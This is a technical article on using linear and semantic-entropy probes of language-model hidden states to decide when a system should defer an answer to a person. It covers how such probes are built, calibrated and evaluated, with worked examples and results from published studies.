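# Probes on internal activations as deferral signals for language models

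## Deferral and the three kinds of signal it can use

A system built on a language model defers when it withholds the model's answer or action and passes the case to a person or another model. To decide when to defer, the system needs a signal that separates likely errors from answers it can safely deliver. One source of this signal is a probe, a small, separately trained classifier that uses the numbers the language model computes internally to predict whether the model's answer is right.

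Suppose, for example, that a clinician describes a patient and asks a small language model on the clinic's own computer for the most likely diagnosis. The system then either delivers the model's answer or withholds it and leaves the question to the clinician. Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, tested a system of this kind on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. When the system delivered every answer, 14.3% were wrong. When it withheld the answers that a probe scored below a threshold, it deferred 8.7% of the questions, and the wrong answers it delivered fell to 9.7% of all questions. On a test set of 1,273 questions, that means it deferred about 111, of which the model had got roughly 59 wrong and 52 right. Deferring 111 questions at random would have caught only about 16 wrong answers. The experiment did not measure how well clinicians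 would have answered the deferred questions.

The acting model is the language model that produces the answer, as distinct from the probe and from whoever receives the deferred case.

### What a probe reads

A language model passes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer computes a new list of numbers from that token's current list and the lists for earlier tokens. The list that one layer produces for one token is called a hidden state. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studied models with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 hidden states. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024) writes a hidden state as $h_p^l(x)$, where $x$ is the input, $p$ is the token position and $l$ is the layer.

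Two token positions matter most for deferral. The prefill state is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model generates anything. The answer state is the hidden state at or near the last token of the finished answer, so it can reflect what the model wrote as well as what the user asked.

A probe turns one hidden state into one score. The usual kind multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

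$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge in language models, uses a logistic regression of this form on the hidden state for a question together with its answer, and treats $p$ as the probability that the answer is correct. A probe trained on answers labeled right or wrong is called a correctness probe.

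### Self-report, output and hidden states

Self-report is the acting model's own expression of its confidence. In the simplest version, the model gives its confidence as a number, either with its answer or in reply to a follow-up query. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, instead show the model its own proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and measure the probability of "True", which they call P(True). Neither version needs further training, and each requires a few more generated tokens or a second short query. The stated number requires access only to the model's text, while P(True) also requires access to its token probabilities. Self-REF takes more setup because it involves fine-tuning the acting model to emit a confidence token after each answer, which requires the ability to change the model's weights.

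An output-only rejector applies a rule to the acting model's text, its token probabilities or several of its answers to the same question. Some of these rules need no training, such as those based on sequence likelihood (the probability the model gave to the answer it wrote) or logit margin (the gap between the scores of the two leading answer options). Both measures require almost no extra computation if the interface returns these scores. Other rules use a second model. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes FrugalGPT, which gives the question, the answer and the identity of the answering model to a small text classifier that returns a reliability score. The operator has to train that classifier and run it on every answer, but needs only text from the acting model.

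Repeated sampling takes the most compute of the three. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, takes five to ten generations per question, according to Kossen and colleagues. In the medical experiment, one direct answer took 9.8 seconds on a data-centre GPU, and three sampled answers took 29.1 seconds.

A probe needs access to the model's hidden states. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024), a comparison of confidence estimators, lists access to the model's weights and training data with correctness labels as the two requirements. A customer who reaches a model only through a text interface therefore cannot use a probe. Running the probe takes very little computation, a single dot product on numbers that the acting model has already computed. A probe on the prefill state can save computation, because the system can defer before the model writes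 a word. On the medical questions, Alkiek and colleagues report that processing the prompt and applying the probe takes 0.08 seconds, compared with 9.8 seconds for a full answer.

This places the probe between the other two kinds of signal. It is a separate classifier with its own weights and training labels, like FrugalGPT's scorer, and the acting model does not have to put its confidence into words. But its only input is the acting model's hidden states, so it cannot detect an error that leaves no trace in them. The weights $w$ are also specific to one layer of one model, so an operator who switches acting models has to fit a new probe.

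The separation can be partial. Alkiek and colleagues fine-tuned the acting model to make its hidden states predict correctness more clearly before they fitted their probes, so some of the signal in the opening example comes from the fine-tuning.

### How to measure a deferral signal

The quality of the signal affects how well the system performs. *Confident or Seek Stronger* (2025) compared methods for passing low-confidence questions from a small model to a larger one. Across more than 1,500 settings, it found that results depended significantly on how closely each method's uncertainty tracked correctness. Measuring this relationship requires a few definitions, starting with what counts as an error.

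Much of the work on probes is called hallucination detection. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) points out that "hallucination" has no universally accepted definition. According to Kossen and colleagues, it first meant output that was nonsensical or unfaithful to a source text and now means content that is nonfactual and arbitrary. Experiments often use simpler labels. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark, trains its version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on only two, "hallucination" and "correct". The definition matters for deferral because a model that repeats the same popular misconception every time is wrong but not arbitrary, so a detector of arbitrary answers may miss the error.

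The deferral rate is the share of all cases that the system hands over. The error among delivered answers is the share of those answers that are wrong. In the medical example, the system deferred 8.7% of the questions and answered the other 91.3%. It delivered wrong answers to 9.7% of all questions, so the error among delivered answers was 9.7/91.3, or 10.6%. The choice of denominator matters more when a system defers more. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance examinations, the same system deferred 23.7% of cases and delivered wrong answers to 17.4% of all questions, which is 22.8% of the answers it delivered. Neither error rate means much without the deferral rate, because a system can avoid delivering any wrong answers by deferring every case.

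AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Take four answers, two right and two wrong, and two invented signals that score them:

| Answer | Outcome | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.90 | 0.99 |
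| 2 | right | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.20 | 0.96 |

There are four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. Signal A ranks answer 1 above both wrong answers, and ranks answer 2 above answer 4 but below answer 3. It orders three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Signal B orders all four correctly, so its AUROC is 1.

Signal B ranks the answers perfectly but is badly calibrated. A signal is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 should be right. Signal B's probabilities average 0.975 on a set of answers of which half are wrong. The Brier score penalizes this miscalibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and a constant guess of 0.5 scores 0.25. Signal A scores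 0.175, while signal B scores about 0.47, which is worse than the constant guess.

The practical effect of this depends on the rule for deferring. A system that defers the lowest-scoring half of its answers needs only the ranking, so with signal B it would catch both errors. With the same signal, a system that delivers every answer scoring above 0.5 would let both errors through. An operator needs calibrated scores to weigh the probability of an error against the burden of deferring.

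Azaria and Mitchell found the same problem in real data. They had a model write 245 factual statements, and human judges found 48.6% of them true. The classifier on the 28th layer ranked these statements with an AUROC of 0.76, but its accuracy was 64% with a cut-off of 0.5. They then used 30% of the statements to choose a better cut-off, which averaged 0.88, and accuracy on the rest was 71%. The classifier's scores were too high for text the model had written itself, and raising the cut-off partly corrected for this.

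### Origins

The linear probe comes from research on image classifiers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each of many layers without influencing the network itself. In ResNet-50, a standard image model, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer they measured. Later layers cannot contain more information about the image than the image does, so the network must have been making that information easier for a simple classifier to use. Kadavath and colleagues sampled a language model's answers to trivia questions, 30 per question, and trained a model to predict from the question alone how likely it was to answer correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". They fine-tuned the whole model along with an added output, so this was not yet a probe on an unchanged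 model. A year later, Azaria and Mitchell left the language model unchanged. They fed it 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained a small neural network to tell true from false using the hidden states from five topics, and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for one model and 83% for another. Asking the first model directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave about 54%.

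The 2022 experiments also raised the concern that any predictor of correctness might learn only which questions are hard for everyone, and nothing about what the particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of roughly equal ability but different training data, and found each somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. Alkiek and colleagues made a more direct comparison on MedQA. A classifier given only the text of the question predicted whether the acting model's direct answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance. A probe on the prefill state, with no fine-tuning of the acting model, reached 0.59. The gap favors probes, but it is small and comes from a single run. The answer state of the same unmodified model gave 0.72, so most of the usable signal on these questions appeared only after the model had written its answer.

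## How a correctness probe is built

To build a correctness probe, a developer has the acting model answer questions with known answers, grades its responses, and stores its hidden states. The developer then chooses which token and layer to read, fits the probe, and adjusts its scores on held-out data. Running the model takes nearly all the compute. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) reports using about 160 GPU-hours, mostly to collect hidden states from six models, while fitting a probe took under three minutes on a CPU.

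### Questions, answers and grades

The questions have to be hard enough for the model to get some of them wrong. If it answers 95% of 1,000 questions correctly, the probe has only 50 errors to learn from. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore chose datasets on which their models did neither very well nor very badly. They also avoided multiple-choice questions, because a lucky guess would be labeled "right" even though the model didn't know the answer.

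The model usually answers each question once with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and so gives the same answer every time. Under random sampling, the model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The label then depends partly on chance, and no probe can predict that part from the question.

Grading is simplest when a program can compare strings. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* counts an answer as right if it contains the reference answer before any wrong alternative. A manual check found this rule accurate on every dataset except one, a set of real Google queries answered from Wikipedia pages. The rule rejected some right answers there, so the researchers had a language model grade answers in that dataset instead. For open-ended questions, a language model often does all the grading. In *HalluTracer*, for example, Guo, Wu and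 colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 grade answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

Grading errors blur the training labels, and they also distort the test of the finished probe. Suppose that 5% of the answers graded right are really wrong and 15% of those graded wrong are really right, and that the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the probe's scores. The measured AUROC is then

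$$0.5 + (A - 0.5)(1 - 0.05 - 0.15)$$

where $A$ is the true value. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.85 would appear to have 0.78. Errors that follow a pattern can do more damage, because the probe can learn the pattern. If the grader tends to reject long answers, a probe can score well just by detecting length. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, checked for this on three datasets. Length alone gave AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61, far below the 0.95 their probes averaged.

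The developer must also decide how to handle refusals. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* drops them from the data, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues count "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Instead of using an answer key, the developer can label each question by how much the model's repeated answers disagree, as in semantic entropy probes.

### Which token to read

The developer next stores the model's hidden states. A model with 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each produces 1.3 billion numbers for 10,000 questions at one token position, or about 2.6 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Some researchers instead store the output of one component inside the layer, such as its attention block. The choice seems to matter little, since *LLMs Know More Than They Show* reports no significant difference between the options in preliminary tests.

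The choice of token matters more. The prefill state can carry information about how well the model handles questions of this kind. But if the model samples one right and one wrong answer to the same question, a probe on the prefill state gives both the same score. A probe on the answer state can distinguish them, and it predicted better on the medical questions described earlier. A long answer, though, may end many words after the part that makes it right or wrong.

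*LLMs Know More Than They Show* therefore tests a third position, the exact answer tokens. These are the tokens that determine whether the answer is correct, such as those of "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". The researchers let four models answer freely on ten datasets and trained a linear probe at each position. Some of the AUROC results appear below. Winobias asks which of two people a pronoun refers to.

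| Model | Dataset | Prefill state | Last answer token | Last exact answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct | Winobias | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct | Math | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama3-8b-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama3-8b-Instruct | Winobias | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama3-8b-Instruct | Math | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

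The signal was already strong at the end of the prompt. It weakened as the model began to write, peaked at the exact answer, and rose again, but less, near the end of the text. Probing the last token of a free-form answer therefore sometimes worked less well than probing the prompt, as with Mistral on TriviaQA. The exact answer was not always the best position either. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, the probe on the base version of Mistral scored 0.88 at the prefill state and 0.84 at the exact answer.

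The gain may be smaller in a deployed system. For factual questions, the researchers found the exact answer tokens by string search when the answer matched the reference, and otherwise prompted a language model to copy the short answer. Right and wrong answers therefore went through partly different procedures, and a probe could pick up traces of that difference. A deployed system has no reference answer to search for, so it has to run an extractor on every answer. In a trial on 1,000 trivia questions, four models extracted the short answer from their own text in 95% to 99% of cases, but the trial did not measure how well a probe performed on the extracted tokens.

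*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) compares three positions within the answer, including its last token and the last exact answer token, across 12 models. Its main findings held at all three positions. The position seems to affect the strength of the signal more than its presence.

### Which layer to read

Probes on early layers usually predict correctness poorly. A developer can use cross-validation to choose a better layer without looking at the test data. This method splits the training set into parts, fits a probe on all but one, scores it on the part left out, and repeats until each part has been left out once. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did this with 10,000 trivia questions set aside for the purpose. Performance leveled off around the middle of the network. The best layer was layer 16 of 32 for one 7-billion-parameter model and layer 76 of 80 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

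Lee and colleagues measured how the choice of layer affects a probe's performance. Across three models and three datasets, a logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.918 on the last layer, 0.941 on the middle layer and 0.952 on the best layer. Averaging the scores of the five layers that did best in cross-validation gave 0.954. The middle layer is thus a fair default for a developer who does not want to search for the best one.

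Instead of choosing one layer, HalluTracer fits a probe at every layer and takes the plain average. Guo and colleagues compared this with an average whose weights were learned from data, and the two AUROCs never differed by more than 0.0072.

### Fitting the probe

Let $z = w \cdot h + b$ be the score that a logistic-regression probe turns into the probability $p$. Fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ that make the following loss as small as possible over $N$ graded answers, where $y_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ was right and 0 if it was wrong:

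$$L(w,b) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The sum penalizes confident mistakes. A right answer scored at 0.9 adds 0.11, while a wrong answer with the same score adds 2.30. The last term, called L2 regularization, penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily.

For a small example, let each hidden state hold only two numbers. Take $w = (1.5, 0.8)$, $b = -0.4$, a right answer with hidden state $(1.2, -0.5)$ and a wrong answer with hidden state $(-0.4, 0.5)$. For the right answer,

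$$z = 1.5 \times 1.2 + 0.8 \times (-0.5) - 0.4 = 1.0, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.0}} = 0.73$$

For the wrong answer, $z = -0.6$ and $p = 0.35$. The losses on the two answers are 0.31 and 0.44, which average 0.38. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.14, so the total loss is 0.52. Doubling $w$ and $b$ would move the probabilities to 0.88 and 0.23 and cut the average to 0.20, but it would raise the penalty to 0.58 and the total loss to 0.77. The penalty thus keeps the fitted probabilities from becoming more extreme than two examples can justify.

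The penalty matters because a real hidden state has thousands of numbers. When a probe has at least as many weights as training examples, it can almost always separate the examples by label perfectly, even if the labels are random. Lee and colleagues found that a much heavier penalty than the usual software default raised the average AUROC on instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests) from 0.935 to 0.957 at the best layer and from 0.889 to 0.921 at the last layer.

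### Calibrating on held-out data

The fitted probabilities can still be too high or too low. Temperature scaling can correct this by dividing every score by a constant $T$ before converting it to a probability. With $T = 2$, a score of 3 gives a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.95. The developer chooses $T$ using graded answers that were not used to fit the probe, because a probe tends to look better calibrated on its training data than on new answers. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, set aside 2,000 of about 20,000 examples for this. HalluTracer instead fits a second logistic regression to the averaged score, which can shift the score as well as rescale it. Neither method changes the ranking of the answers, and therefore the AUROC, as long as the multiplier is positive.

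A probe's calibration may not carry over to a different kind of question, even when its ranking does. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted a probe for Ministral 8B on trivia questions and tested it on questions about which country a city is in. The probe ranked the city questions with an AUROC of 0.84. But with the cut-off chosen on trivia, it classified only 50% of them correctly, no better than chance. Fitting both the probe and the cut-off on city questions raised this to 77%.

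### Predicting success from the question alone

Those experiments are the fullest test of how far the prefill state can go. The team used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and an even simpler probe than logistic regression, the difference of means. They averaged the prefill states of the questions a model answered correctly, and separately those of the questions it got wrong. Writing these averages as $\mu_{\text{right}}$ and $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$, the probe is

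$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score measures how far a hidden state lies from the midpoint in the direction of the right answers. If the averages in the two-number example were $(1.0, 0.5)$ and $(-0.2, -0.4)$, then $w = (1.2, 0.9)$, and the two hidden states would score 0.31 and −0.37. These are distances and not probabilities, so a system that needs probabilities has to add a calibration step.

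The researchers fitted each probe on trivia questions and tested it on five other datasets. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on embeddings of the question text from a separate OpenAI model. The regression could learn which questions the acting model tends to get wrong, but had no access to that model's hidden states. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Prefill probe | Text-only classifier |
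|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same source as training) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the text-only classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, and a more flexible text-only classifier beat it for all six. A developer who expects only familiar kinds of questions could therefore use a text-only classifier instead of the probe. On new kinds of questions (birth years, cities and simple arithmetic), the probe beat the text-only logistic regression for every model. This is better evidence than the trivia result that the prefill state contains information about the particular model, not just about which questions are generally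 hard. The researchers also asked each model beforehand how confident it was of answering correctly. This stated confidence usually predicted success less well than the probe, but for the 70-billion-parameter model it did better on simple arithmetic, with an AUROC of 0.91 against the probe's 0.84.

Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions although the prompt asked for an answer. These questions had lower probe scores than the ones the models tried and got wrong, which suggests that the probe measures something like confidence. The training labels may account for part of this difference, because "I don't know" counted as wrong and any such replies in the training data pulled the average of the wrong answers towards them. But the scores separated these replies from other wrong answers even though both had the same label. Among the correct birth years that one model gave, those of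 Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores, which is also consistent with the probe measuring confidence.

The trivia probe failed on GSM8K, whose problems take several steps of arithmetic. The models got between 10.7% and 44.3% of these problems right, and the probe could barely predict which ones. Training the probe on more trivia questions did not help. The results on simple arithmetic rule out a general problem with numbers. When the researchers fitted the probe on GSM8K itself, it classified 65% to 67% of the problems correctly, so the prefill state held some information about success on word problems, but in a different direction from the one fitted on trivia. Poor transfer between tasks is common with probes. The worked examples in the prompt gave each answer as a bare number, so the experiment does not show how well a probe would work if the model first wrote out its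 reasoning.

### Linear and more complex probes

Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network as their probe, and later designs are more complex. Lee and colleagues tested whether the added complexity helps, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets of factual and hallucinated texts. The models read these texts rather than writing them, and each probe used the hidden state at the last token. The average AUROCs were as follows.

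| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 |
| Difference of means corrected for correlated noise | 0.920 |
| L2-regularized logistic regression | 0.952 |
| Neural network with 256 hidden units | 0.952 |
| Eleven more elaborate designs | 0.680–0.890 |

The neural network can draw curved boundaries between the two classes, but its score never differed from the logistic regression's by more than 0.002 on any combination of model and dataset. This is the experiment's best evidence that a straight boundary was enough. The elaborate designs used features such as the change in a hidden state from layer to layer. The team built most of them to isolate one idea at a time, so their low scores are weaker evidence against published systems tuned for other settings.

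Logistic regression beat the plain difference of means because the numbers in a hidden state vary together for reasons unrelated to truth. If two of them rise and fall together with the topic, a probe can subtract one from the other to cancel out the topic. The difference of means doesn't make this correction. Adding it with shrinkage linear discriminant analysis closed about 73% of the gap between the two methods.

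Lee and colleagues also removed the difference between the class averages from the hidden states, and detection fell to 0.499. They conclude that the signal is mostly a "mean shift", a displacement of one class from the other. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because once the two classes have the same average, the weights that minimize the logistic loss are all zero, and a linear probe must fall to chance on any data.

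A more serious limit is that a deferral system must judge text the model wrote itself. In a pilot with 817 TruthfulQA examples, the team fitted the mean-shift direction on ready-made texts and applied it to hidden states from the model's own answers. The AUROC was 0.477, about chance, whereas a probe tested on the ready-made texts had reached 0.943. Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment on freely generated text in which neural networks did beat linear probes. A regularized logistic regression is a sensible first choice, but the developer should fit it on the acting model's own graded answers and test whether a more complex probe does better on such answers.

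### How many graded answers it takes

The simplest probes need few examples. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got useful results from as few as 160 trivia questions, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540. The largest model needed fewer examples than the small ones. Logistic regression can fit noise more easily and seems to need somewhat more examples. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, a probe restricted to three directions did better with 200 examples or fewer, and logistic regression on the full hidden state did better with 500 or more. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* used 10,000 training questions for most datasets, but about 2,000 for mathematics.

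A developer can fit a first probe with a few hundred graded answers, but needs more to choose a layer, calibrate the scores and test the result. A model that rarely errs has to answer many more questions to produce enough mistakes.

### Frozen and fine-tuned models

All the probes above leave the acting model's weights frozen. The alternative is to train the model itself so that correctness becomes easier to read. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues compared the two approaches on three base models and their instruction-tuned versions. With the model frozen, they trained a small neural network as a probe on the last layer's hidden state, given the question and the proposed answer. In a second version, they trained the probe together with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the model. A third version kept the adapters but had no separate probe. Instead, the model was asked in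 a prompt whether the answer was correct and replied with a token for yes or no, which is a form of self-report.

They tested all three on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. On multiple-choice questions, the frozen probe alone beat methods that needed no training. When the models had to write their own answers, good performance required fine-tuning, and about 1,000 graded examples were enough to beat those methods. The frozen probe might have done better on a different layer, since it read the last one, which worked poorly in later experiments by Lee and colleagues. The 2024 comparison therefore does not show how much fine-tuning would add to a well-regularized probe on a better layer.

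Fine-tuning also takes more compute and is easier to get wrong. Each run took one to three GPU-days. Kapoor and colleagues had to add a penalty that kept the adapted model's predictions close to the original's. The penalty cut the average gap between stated probability and actual accuracy from 29.9 to 10.8 percentage points, but hardly changed AUROC. Adapters also alter the model's computation, so leaving them on while it answers can change the answers. An operator can switch them on only for scoring, but then has to process each question and answer a second time, which loses much of a frozen probe's speed advantage.

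## Semantic entropy probes

A correctness probe needs graded answers, but an operator may have no answer key for the questions users ask. Kossen and colleagues proposed the semantic entropy probe (SEP), which needs no grades. They train it to predict semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning of the acting model's answers would vary if it answered the same question several times.

### How to compute semantic entropy

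Suppose a user asks where Albert Einstein was born. The model answers ten times, sampling each token from its predicted probabilities. A second language model then compares the answers in pairs and judges whether one entails the other, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. "Ulm" and "He was born in Ulm" therefore share a group, but "Ulm" and "Germany" do not, because being born in Ulm implies being born in Germany but not the reverse. Kossen and colleagues used DeBERTa-Large, a small language model, to compare short answers and GPT-3.5 to compare full sentences.

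Let $N$ be the number of sampled answers, $K$ the number of groups and $n_k$ the number of answers in group $k$. Semantic entropy is then

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N} \ln \frac{n_k}{N}$$

If six answers mean Ulm, three mean Munich and one means Bern, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and

$$H = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

$H$ is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, five pairs with different meanings give 1.61, and ten answers with different meanings give 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides $H$ by the logarithm of the number of samples, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The Einstein example would score 0.39 on that scale.

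The formula printed in the June 2024 version of the paper by Kossen and colleagues divides each count by the number of groups instead of the number of samples, and *ShED-HD* (2025) repeats it. This must be a misprint. In the Einstein example, it would give shares of 2, 1 and 0.33, which add up to more than 1. It would also give an entropy of −1.02, but entropy cannot be negative. The entropies Kossen and colleagues report are positive and within the range possible for ten samples. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) gives the formula with the number of samples.

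Semantic entropy can detect only errors that vary from one answer to the next, since ten answers that repeat the same mistake have an entropy of 0. On TruthfulQA, where the questions tend to elicit such repeated mistakes, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy.

### From entropy to a probe

Ten answers take roughly ten times as much computation as one, and the comparisons add to that. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. A SEP moves this work to the training stage, in four steps:

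1. For each training question, the developer samples ten answers and computes their semantic entropy.
2. The acting model also answers the question once in the ordinary way, and the developer stores a hidden state from that run.
3. The developer chooses a cut-off and labels each question "high" or "low" in entropy.
4. A logistic regression learns to predict the label from the hidden state.

In use, the acting model answers once, and the probe returns the probability that semantic entropy is high. The developer can also train the probe on the prefill state.

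The cut-off $\gamma$ in step 3 comes from a rule for splitting data in regression trees. It minimizes the squared distances between the entropies and the average of their own group:

$$\sum_{H_j < \gamma}(H_j - m_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{H_j \geq \gamma}(H_j - m_{\text{high}})^2$$

Here $H_j$ is the entropy of question $j$, and $m_{\text{low}}$ and $m_{\text{high}}$ are the two averages. For example, five questions might have entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 0.90 and 1.61. A cut between 0 and 0.33 gives a total of 0.82, a cut between 0.33 and 0.90 gives 0.32, and a cut between 0.90 and 1.61 gives 0.54. The second cut gives the smallest total, so the rule labels the last two questions "high". The exact cut-off seems to matter little, since the probes did only slightly worse when Kossen and colleagues put half the questions in each class. In early tests, replacing the two classes with graded labels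 did not improve the results.

None of these steps requires knowing the correct answer, so a developer could train a SEP on questions from the system's own traffic, which have no answer key. Training does take a lot of sampling. Kossen and colleagues used 2,000 questions for short answers, which means 20,000 sampled answers. A system that computed semantic entropy for each query would generate as many after 2,000 queries, so beyond that point the probe requires less sampling in total.

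The score is a probability of high semantic entropy, not of error, so an operator still has to grade some answers to know how many errors a given cut-off would let through.

### Whether hidden states predict entropy

Kossen and colleagues tested SEPs on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-3.8B. The questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD (questions written about Wikipedia passages), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NQ Open (real Google queries). The models gave either short answers of about 15 characters or sentences of about 100 characters. The probes read either the prefill state or the hidden state at the second-last token of the answer.

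For short answers, SEPs on the answer state predicted whether entropy was high with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the question set. Probes on later layers usually did better. Probes on the prefill state scored only slightly lower, so much of the information about disagreement is present before the model begins its answer. For full-sentence answers, the best layer was more often in the middle of the network. The researchers suggest that the last layers mostly choose the next word, and in a long sentence that choice often has little to do with whether the whole answer is uncertain.

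Question type can explain some of the highest scores. For Llama-2-7B on BioASQ, even probes on early layers did very well. BioASQ is the only one of the four datasets with many yes–no questions, which have low semantic entropy because their answers have few possible meanings. A probe can score well on BioASQ by recognizing yes–no questions, without any information about what the model knows.

The researchers also tested whether the probe's score changes when semantic entropy changes. Each TriviaQA question comes with a passage that contains the answer, which they normally left out. When they put the passage before the question, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The SEP's predicted probabilities of high entropy, which had been concentrated around 0.9, also fell, even though the SEP had never been trained on prompts with passages.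 This is good evidence that the probe responds to more than the question's topic, since the questions stayed the same. But the passages also made the prompts longer and changed their format. Adding irrelevant passages of the same length would show how much of the drop came from including the answer.

### Familiar and unseen tasks

For deferral, the SEP must predict errors, not just entropy. Kossen and colleagues compared SEPs with correctness probes trained on the same number of questions. The table shows the SEP's AUROC minus the correctness probe's, in points (hundredths), averaged over the question sets, with standard errors. Both probes read the answer state.

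| Model | Answers | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | short | 2.8 ± 1.4 | 10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3-3.8B | short | 2.1 ± 0.8 | 9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | short | −0.5 ± 2.6 | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | short | 1.3 ± 0.7 | 7.9 ± 3.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | sentence | −1.9 ± 7.5 | 2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | sentence | −2.0 ± 2.1 | 6.2 ± 1.9 |

On familiar tasks the two kinds of probe performed about equally, which is a good result for the SEP because it trains without grades. On unseen tasks the SEP did better for every model. Each average covers only four question sets, so the standard errors are rough, but it would be surprising if all six differences favored the SEP by chance.

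The paper gives two conflicting descriptions of the test on unseen tasks. According to the caption of a chart comparing layers, the researchers trained each probe on every question set except the one they tested it on. According to the main text and the appendix, they trained each probe on one question set and tested it on the other three. The appendix applies this second description to the paper's tables, so the last column above comes from probes trained on a single question set. That is a hard test for a correctness probe, because the probe can learn patterns that hold only in that set. A developer who trained on several kinds of questions might see a smaller gap.

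Semantic entropy computed from ten sampled answers predicted errors better than SEPs did. So did a version of P(True) that shows the model ten sampled answers before asking whether its answer is true. Neither method has trained weights to transfer between tasks, but both need ten extra answers for every question.

### Why semantic entropy might transfer better

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for the SEP's advantage on unseen tasks. The first is that semantic entropy is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world and a fallible grader, so hidden states should predict entropy more easily. On familiar tasks, AUROCs were clearly higher for entropy than for correctness. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because yes–no questions made entropy easier to predict on BioASQ, and grading mistakes lower a correctness probe's measured AUROC even when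 its predictions are good. An easier target should also have helped the SEP detect errors on familiar tasks, but it had almost no advantage there.

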